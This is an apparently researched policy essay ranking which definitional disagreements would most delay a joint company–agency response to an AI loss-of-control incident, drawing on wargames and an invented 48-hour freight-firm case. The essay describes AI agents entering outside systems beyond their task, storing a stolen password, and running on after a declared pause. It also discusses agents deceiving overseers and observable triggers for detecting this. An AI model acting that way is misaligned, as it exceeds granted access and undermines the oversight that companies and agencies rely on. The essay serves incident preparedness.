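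The clearest remark about professional differences comes from a planning workshop in Canada, not a simulated crisis. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the government's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to discuss five futures, from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, quotes one participant's observation that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". This is one person's impression of one day, but if it is true more widely, an engineer might begin a crisis call by explaining how the fault arose while an intelligence officer is waiting to hear what could happen next. Several participants said the workshop was the first time that people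 with such different perspectives had met on these questions.

RAND's crisis games are better documented, but most of their participants came from government and research institutes. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants play the US president's senior security advisers and have to respond before anyone knows who did it. Of the 50 participants across four sessions, 17 were current or former officials, 33 were analysts, and none came from an AI company.

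Participants understood the words and the casualty figures in the same way. Their advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prevent further moves, for instance around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| An AI agent acting on its own | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

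Participants considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. This was a difference of belief that a shared glossary wouldn't have settled. Participants looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting military communications. They also wanted to be able to analyze AI models quickly and expected to need the AI companies' help, so the experts they most needed were missing from the game. In the second half, participants learned that AI agents were responsible, but in a real emergency nobody could count on being told.

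They still disagreed after that. Some thought the public might have to help, perhaps by destroying infected machines, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND's European arm ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 at a time. The officials played cabinet ministers facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had funded. Without agreed thresholds, they debated whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, which took time they could have used to respond. They also had a reason not to act against the developer, since doing so meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company,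 and they had no independent way to check the developer's account of the risk.

These games lasted hours, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. RAND has also run larger games, including one about an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes its ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. But an exercise made up mainly of officials and analysts can't show how a company's engineers would describe the problem, or what its lawyers would let them say.

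### What carries over to AI

The Avianca crew could have called "Mayday" in 1990 but didn't, and AI has no equivalent term. Even plans for losing control of AI start at different points. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher's (2026) containment framework focuses on AI operating outside anyone's control. An agent that its developer hasn't noticed but could still switch off might meet RAND's definition and not Gruetzemacher's. Two agencies that each adopted one of these definitions could therefore disagree about whether to start their plans.

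The Paris Peace Forum (2026) finds a similar split in cybersecurity, where the risks from AI span three disciplines that different communities hardly treat as one. In the Avianca case, information about the plane's fuel got lost when one controller handed the flight to another. An AI company's warning might similarly pass from an engineer to a manager, a lawyer and a government duty officer before anyone acts on it. Each of them may interpret a word like "critical" differently, so a simple precaution is to use a number or a plain fact, which is more likely to be passed on accurately.

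Interests are harder to deal with. A pilot who says "Mayday" gets help and a clear runway, but a company that says "we have lost control" can expect investigators, angry customers and perhaps an order to shut down its best product while its rivals carry on. This makes an AI emergency more like Fukushima than Avianca, because the party with the data would be harmed by using the word. TEPCO had an exact definition of "meltdown" and the measurements to apply it, and it still avoided the word. Covid showed a similar problem, since attaching a burdensome measure to a label gives people a reason to dispute the label.

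Officials in Japan still got the damage estimate within three days. A rule for AI could similarly require a company to report facts, such as which outside systems an agent has entered, how many copies are running and whether the logs are intact, before anyone decides what to call the event. Companies could still present the facts misleadingly, as TEPCO's public statements suggest they might, but they would have less room to do so than with a label. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, suggest that frontier developers keep formal routes for escalating problems, which staff could use to make such a report.

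None of this helps if the company doesn't know anything is wrong. The Avianca crew could read their fuel gauges and TEPCO had its simulation, but OpenAI didn't notice in July that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

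## Which differences would most delay a joint response

In an emergency, disagreement about what "pause" means would delay a joint response much more than disagreement about the definition of AGI. The groups can agree to cut a dangerous agent off from the internet without agreeing on what AGI is, but if they mean different things by "pause", they may not find out until the agent has acted again. No study has measured these delays.

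### Four tests

A difference is likely to delay a joint response if the answers to these questions are yes.

- Does it change what someone does in the first days?
- Is it likely to go unnoticed until then?
- Does it divide people who have to act together?
- Do those people lack a rule that would let them act without settling it?

The question about action matters most, because a difference that changes nobody's behavior can't cost time, however bitterly people argue about it.

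People can plan around a difference they have noticed. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds something similar in models of rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, where public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation and private ones lead to conflict traps. An AI company and a government are not rivals in that sense, so the models give a reason to worry about hidden differences but can't show how long they would delay a joint response.

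A disagreement between a company and a security agency is more urgent to settle than one between two professors, because a joint response needs both organizations. The company has the logs and can switch off its own copies of the model, while the agency can warn other victims and call on the rest of the government.

Some rules let people act while they still disagree. China's Emergency Response Law, for example, covers emergencies in general and sets out four phases, from prevention and early warning to rescue and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats this system as a foundation for handling AI risks, and defines an AI catastrophe by losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. Officials could apply that definition by measuring the losses, without deciding whether an AI had escaped or a person had misused it. But a rule based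 on damage alone would apply only after the damage had occurred. The criteria for readiness in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, but they do not include agreed definitions.

### The ranking

The ranking below is the author's inference from the evidence on each notion, and nobody has tested it. It covers only the period after someone discovers a problem.

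| Rank | Difference | Changes action in the first days? | Unnoticed until then? | Divides people who must act together? | No rule for acting without settling it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a "pause" stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | When control is lost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 3 | How AI fails | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 4 | How much risk is acceptable | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
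| 5 | How large a catastrophe is | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 6 | What alignment means | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| 7 | What AGI means | No | No | Partly | No |

A misunderstanding about what a pause covers would delay a joint response most, because it can leave everyone believing the danger has ended. Nobody then has a reason to check what has stopped, so the mistake lasts until something else goes wrong. No US law defines what a pause must include.

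Disagreement over when control is lost can keep a response from starting, because some emergency plans and reporting duties depend on whether it has been lost. This disagreement ranks below the one over the pause for two reasons. People can sometimes act without settling it, as Hugging Face did when it cancelled the stolen credentials, and the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't depend on it.

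Differences in failure models affect almost every early step, including whether to wipe or preserve a machine and whom to call. But these differences tend to become clear as soon as people explain what they are doing, and some steps make sense whatever caused the failure.

Differences over acceptable risk matter mainly when someone wants to switch a system back on. The parties may then find that they have very different limits, and no law sets a numerical limit.

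State laws already define how large a catastrophe must be for reporting purposes, and a lawyer can look up the figures. An official who, like Senator Cruz, sees the risk as losing to China is a harder case, but politicians say this openly, so other people can expect the disagreement.

People disagree about the meaning of "alignment" more than that of almost any other word, often without noticing, but in an emergency they can isolate an agent without agreeing on what its goals should have been. They would have more trouble responding together if the emergency were a refusal like the one that worried Representative McGuire.

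The disagreement over AGI would delay a joint response least, because it is public and no early step depends on it. The possible exception is the difference over what to call the talks between the United States and China.

Third place for failure models is the least certain ranking. In RAND's cyberattack game, participants favored incompatible responses for different suspects, which is a reason to rank this difference first. The warnings that OpenAI missed may be another. But participants also found steps that suited whichever suspect was responsible. If responders can find such steps quickly, differences over failure models might cause less delay than differences over acceptable risk.

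### Forty-eight hours

In this invented case, set in January 2027, a company is testing how well its newest model can hack. An engineer sees in the network logs that several agents have logged in to a freight firm's scheduling system. Nobody is hurt, and little is damaged.

The company can stop its agents, report what they did or wait for more facts. Its outside evaluator can advise it but can't stop them, and her contract forbids her to tell anyone else without the company's consent. A national security agency can warn the freight firm and other possible victims, but it can't order a shutdown and won't know what happened until someone reports it.

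| Hours | What happens | Time taken | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The engineer takes the login for a fault in the test network, closes the gap and lets the tests continue | 5 | How AI fails |
| 5–8 | A safety researcher raises the alarm, and managers argue about whether they have lost control, the condition for starting their emergency plan | 3 | When control is lost |
| 8–12 | The company stops the tests and calls the evaluator, who reads the logs | 4 | Necessary work |
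| 12–14 | The evaluator calls the agents "misaligned", and the company's lawyers want the word removed | 2 | What alignment means |
| 14–17 | The lawyers work out whether any law requires a report | 3 | When control is lost, and how large a catastrophe is |
| 17–26 | The chief executive waits, because a product launch is a week away | 9 | The company's interest |
| 26–29 | The company calls the agency, whose duty officer looks for the person directing the agents | 3 | How AI fails |
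| 29–39 | The officer believes that the model is off, but some copies are still running | 10 | What a "pause" stops |
| 39–40 | The company stops the remaining copies | 1 | Necessary work |
| 40–48 | The company, the evaluator and the agency disagree about when to restart | 8 | How much risk is acceptable |

At hour 8 the company's incident manager wrote that it had "paused the model", by which he meant the hacking tests. Staff were still using the same model to write code, and the test agents had saved the freight firm's password in a folder that the coding agents could read. The duty officer heard about the pause at hour 29 and turned to warning other firms, which made sense if the model was off. At hour 39 the freight firm reported another login. The company stopped the copies that were still running at hour 40, 32 hours after the pause.

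The lawyers correctly judged at hour 14 that waiting was legal, because no deadline that could have applied fell within the first 48 hours. Nobody was hurt and the losses were small, so the only state category that might fit was the one for models that deceive their developer, and nobody knew yet whether the agents had done that.

By hour 14, the evaluator thought the agency should be told. She couldn't tell it herself without breaking her contract, so she advised the company to call and waited. If the contract had let her notify the agency of any login to an outside system, the nine hours the chief executive took would have mattered much less.

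By hour 40 the three parties had finished the urgent work and turned to the restart. The company's engineers had closed the gap and thought a repeat was very unlikely. The evaluator wanted to know why the agents had saved the password, and the officer wanted an assurance that it would never happen again, which nobody could give. Their disagreement delayed the restart, which kept staff from their coding tools but put nobody in danger. An official's assistant asked whether the incident counted as superintelligence, but the people handling it carried on without an answer.

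The invented hours illustrate where each difference would cause delay, but they can't confirm the ranking. Differences over failure models took eight hours in this version and arguments over control took at most six, but another version could easily reverse that.

### How much of the delay comes from interest

The chief executive knew what had happened and what an official would want to hear, but she waited nine hours because a launch was due. TEPCO likewise knew what "meltdown" meant. The officials and experts in IST's survey also named obstacles other than terminology. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents feared the US government's dependence on the industry's expertise would lead to regulatory capture, in which companies end up steering the officials who are supposed to supervise them. On this view, a ranking of misunderstandings leaves out the larger problem of conflicting interests.

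The political scientist Robert Jervis offers good support for the objection. His *War and Misperception* (1988) argues that states can go to war even when they see each other accurately. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at about 50% and its navy expected to lose half its forces. In 1941 Japan did misjudge the United States, expecting it to accept defeat in a limited war. But Jervis thought Japan's leaders might have attacked without that mistake, because avoiding war meant giving up control of China, which they saw as sacrificing the nation's survival. Better understanding can even make a war start sooner. Jervis wrote that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance of forces favored them.

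Jervis suggested asking whether correcting a given misperception would have kept the peace. We can similarly ask which corrections would have shortened the 40 hours before the last copy stopped. If all three parties had used every word in the same sense, they would have saved at most 18 hours, less than half of the delay. Ten of those hours concerned the pause, six concerned control and reporting, and two concerned "misaligned". Another eight hours came from different beliefs about the cause, which only evidence could settle. The company's interest accounted for nine hours and necessary work for five.

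In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recommends first asking whether hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds that it is rarely simply one or the other. A company that expects punishment for any admission will report late. The agency then concludes that the company is hiding things and punishes it more harshly, which confirms the company's fear. Both might have preferred prompt reports and milder treatment. Jervis also noticed that leaders who get an unwelcome surprise usually decide that they misread the other side's motives, when they may have misread its situation. An official who hears about a breach a week late may suspect a cover-up, although the company may not have known about the breach any sooner.

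A company's self-interest probably explains more of the delay before a report than any definition does. But vague words make it easier for a company to act on that interest. It can defend saying "We have paused the model" while some copies are still running. If an official asks whether every copy is off, the company has to tell the truth or lie, and a lie is much riskier than a vague answer. Precise questions therefore remove some of the delay that self-interest causes.

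### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

Most of these differences seem harmless under a way of cooperating that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to a particular driver, without sharing a theory of punishment. They can agree to protect an endangered species whether they feel obliged to nature, want stable ecosystems or think the species might yield a medicine. Judges rely on such agreements because they have to decide many cases quickly with colleagues whose basic principles they don't share. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein added that when people disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

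In the freight case, everyone could have agreed at hour 0 to cut the agents' access to outside systems. The engineer would have done it to contain a bug, the safety researcher to contain a scheming model, and the duty officer to lock out an intruder. Failure models affect almost every step, but they rank third mainly because people can agree on an action for different reasons. That is also why alignment and AGI rank so low.

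Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on a principle but disagree about cases. Most people think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. US legislators have created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and have left others to decide what those terms mean. "Pause the model" and "report any loss of control" are agreements of this kind. An incident manager and a duty officer, neither of whom helped write them, have to decide what they mean in the middle of the night. The objection is therefore weakest against the two top-ranked differences.

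*Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes applying Sunstein's idea to people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. Both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, one group to protect vulnerable people and the other because of what advanced AI might later do. The paper warns that such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where it would stop holding. It is also a stopgap, and settling for it early can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on a principle as broad as responsible AI development, which hides the disagreement and produces no action.

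Brittleness matters less in an emergency, since an agreement to cut off an agent has to last only a few days. But the agreement predictably ends when responders must decide whether to restart the system. At hour 40 the engineer thought that closing the gap was enough, while the evaluator wanted an explanation first. Nobody had needed to discuss their reasons at hour 0, but those reasons now determined when each of them would accept a restart. Responders could save time by agreeing before an emergency on what they would need to see before switching a system back on.

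### What vague words are good for

Someone could also defend vague terms because they bring people together. The EU and 28 countries might not have signed the Bletchley declaration if it had exactly defined loss of control of AI. AI ethicists and researchers who fear an AI takeover can campaign together for "safe" AI for years without agreeing on what "safe" means.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) acknowledge briefly that deliberate ambiguity can strengthen social bonds between people with a shared background. A footnote mentions political theorists' idea of an "empty signifier", a word whose open meaning can unite people with different demands. The paper is mainly about words that have several definite meanings at once. A speaker benefits from the impressive meaning and retreats to the narrow one when challenged, a practice the paper calls "glosslighting".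 One example is "alignment", which suggests to the public that AI is in harmony with human values, though developers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model satisfies preferences collected from people. Speakers can do this without intending to mislead, as long as the misreading is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

"Pause" seems to work the same way. A company that announces one may get credit for stopping everything, then later say truthfully that it stopped one kind of training. LaCroix and colleagues don't discuss this word, and they give examples of usage but don't measure what officials understood. They also treat talk of superintelligence as part of AI hype, which many safety researchers would reject, but their point about deniability doesn't depend on that judgment.

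Vague terms therefore make it easier to build a coalition before an emergency, but during one they help the party with the most information. Governments can use vague terms in a declaration that many countries will sign, and exact ones in the much shorter document that tells a company and an agency what to do in an emergency. The ranking suggests that this plan needs to define "pause" and "loss of control" exactly, but can leave "AGI" and "alignment" vague with little harm, or omit them.

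### Preparing in advance

The most useful remedy, judged by the same four questions, would change what people do in the first days, reveal hidden differences beforehand, reach the people who have to act together, and let them act without settling their other differences.

The most promising remedy by this measure is a trigger worded as an observable event, clearly enough that a tired person could tell from a log whether it had happened.

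| Wording that needs a judgment | Wording that someone can check |
|---|---|
| The company has lost control of an agent | An agent has connected to a computer that is not on its task's approved list |
| An agent has deceived the people overseeing it | An agent's report of what it did differs from the log |
| The company has paused the model | Every copy that can reach a network is off, and the agency has the list of copies |
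| There is a risk of catastrophe | A hospital, power, water or payment system has failed after an agent connected to it |

The login in the freight case met the condition in the first row at hour 0. If a rule had required the engineer to stop every copy with network access, and she had followed it, the last copy would have been off by about hour 1 instead of hour 40, even if she still believed the cause was a network fault. The chief executive could still have delayed the call to the agency, but if the rule had also set a deadline for the call, missing it would have broken the rule instead of being within her discretion.

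Companies already have triggers, but these mostly depend on what a model can do. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, which require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable. Because these triggers are internal and based on capability, an agency can't rely on them to decide how to respond to what an agent has just done. Companies and other parties could therefore have their first critical conversations during a crisis. The February warning levels from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are closer to what an agency needs, because they mostly describe observed incidents. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people are using, and level 3 covers several incidents with the same pattern in different places. But level 4 includes "evidence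 of strategic concealment", which requires someone to judge why an agent acted as it did.

Observable triggers have weaknesses besides false alarms. A company could write an approved list so broad that no connection falls outside it. A trigger also fails if nobody reads the logs, and a company that expects trouble from finding that a trigger was met has a reason not to look. Outside evaluators could reduce both problems by checking the lists and the logs. No trigger of this kind would catch a gradual surrender of decisions to AI, because there is no single event to record.

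Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a standard glossary ninth for cost-effectiveness, a score that combined an area's importance, the effort it would need and how much people were already doing about it. The glossary ranked that high partly because it would take little effort. The exact rank means little, because only fourteen workshop participants rated importance and seven other experts judged how hard each project would be. The same process ranked playbooks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness, and information and incident sharing second for importance.

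Gekker and colleagues propose a living glossary that records competing definitions and where people use them, along with workshops, surveys of usage and tests of whether the definitions help readers. They warn against standardizing too early, and point out that some disagreements come from different assumptions, which a glossary can only document. The glossary would be good at revealing hidden differences, but it wouldn't let people act without settling them, and few people would consult it during an emergency. In the freight case, even perfect definitions would have saved at most 18 hours, while a trigger that everyone obeyed would have saved about 39.

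A very short glossary would be more useful in an emergency than a complete one. Gekker and colleagues advise concentrating on the confusions with the worst consequences, so a company and an agency should start with "pause" and "loss of control". The company and agency could write the definitions into the playbook, next to the telephone numbers, so that the duty officer routinely asks for a list of running copies.

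Jervis suspected that states get along more often because their dealings are routine and tightly constrained than because they perceive each other accurately, though he admitted that scholars know little about this because they prefer to study conflict. Joint exercises could build such routines between companies and agencies, if the players include the lawyers who would decide whether to call and the duty officer who would answer.
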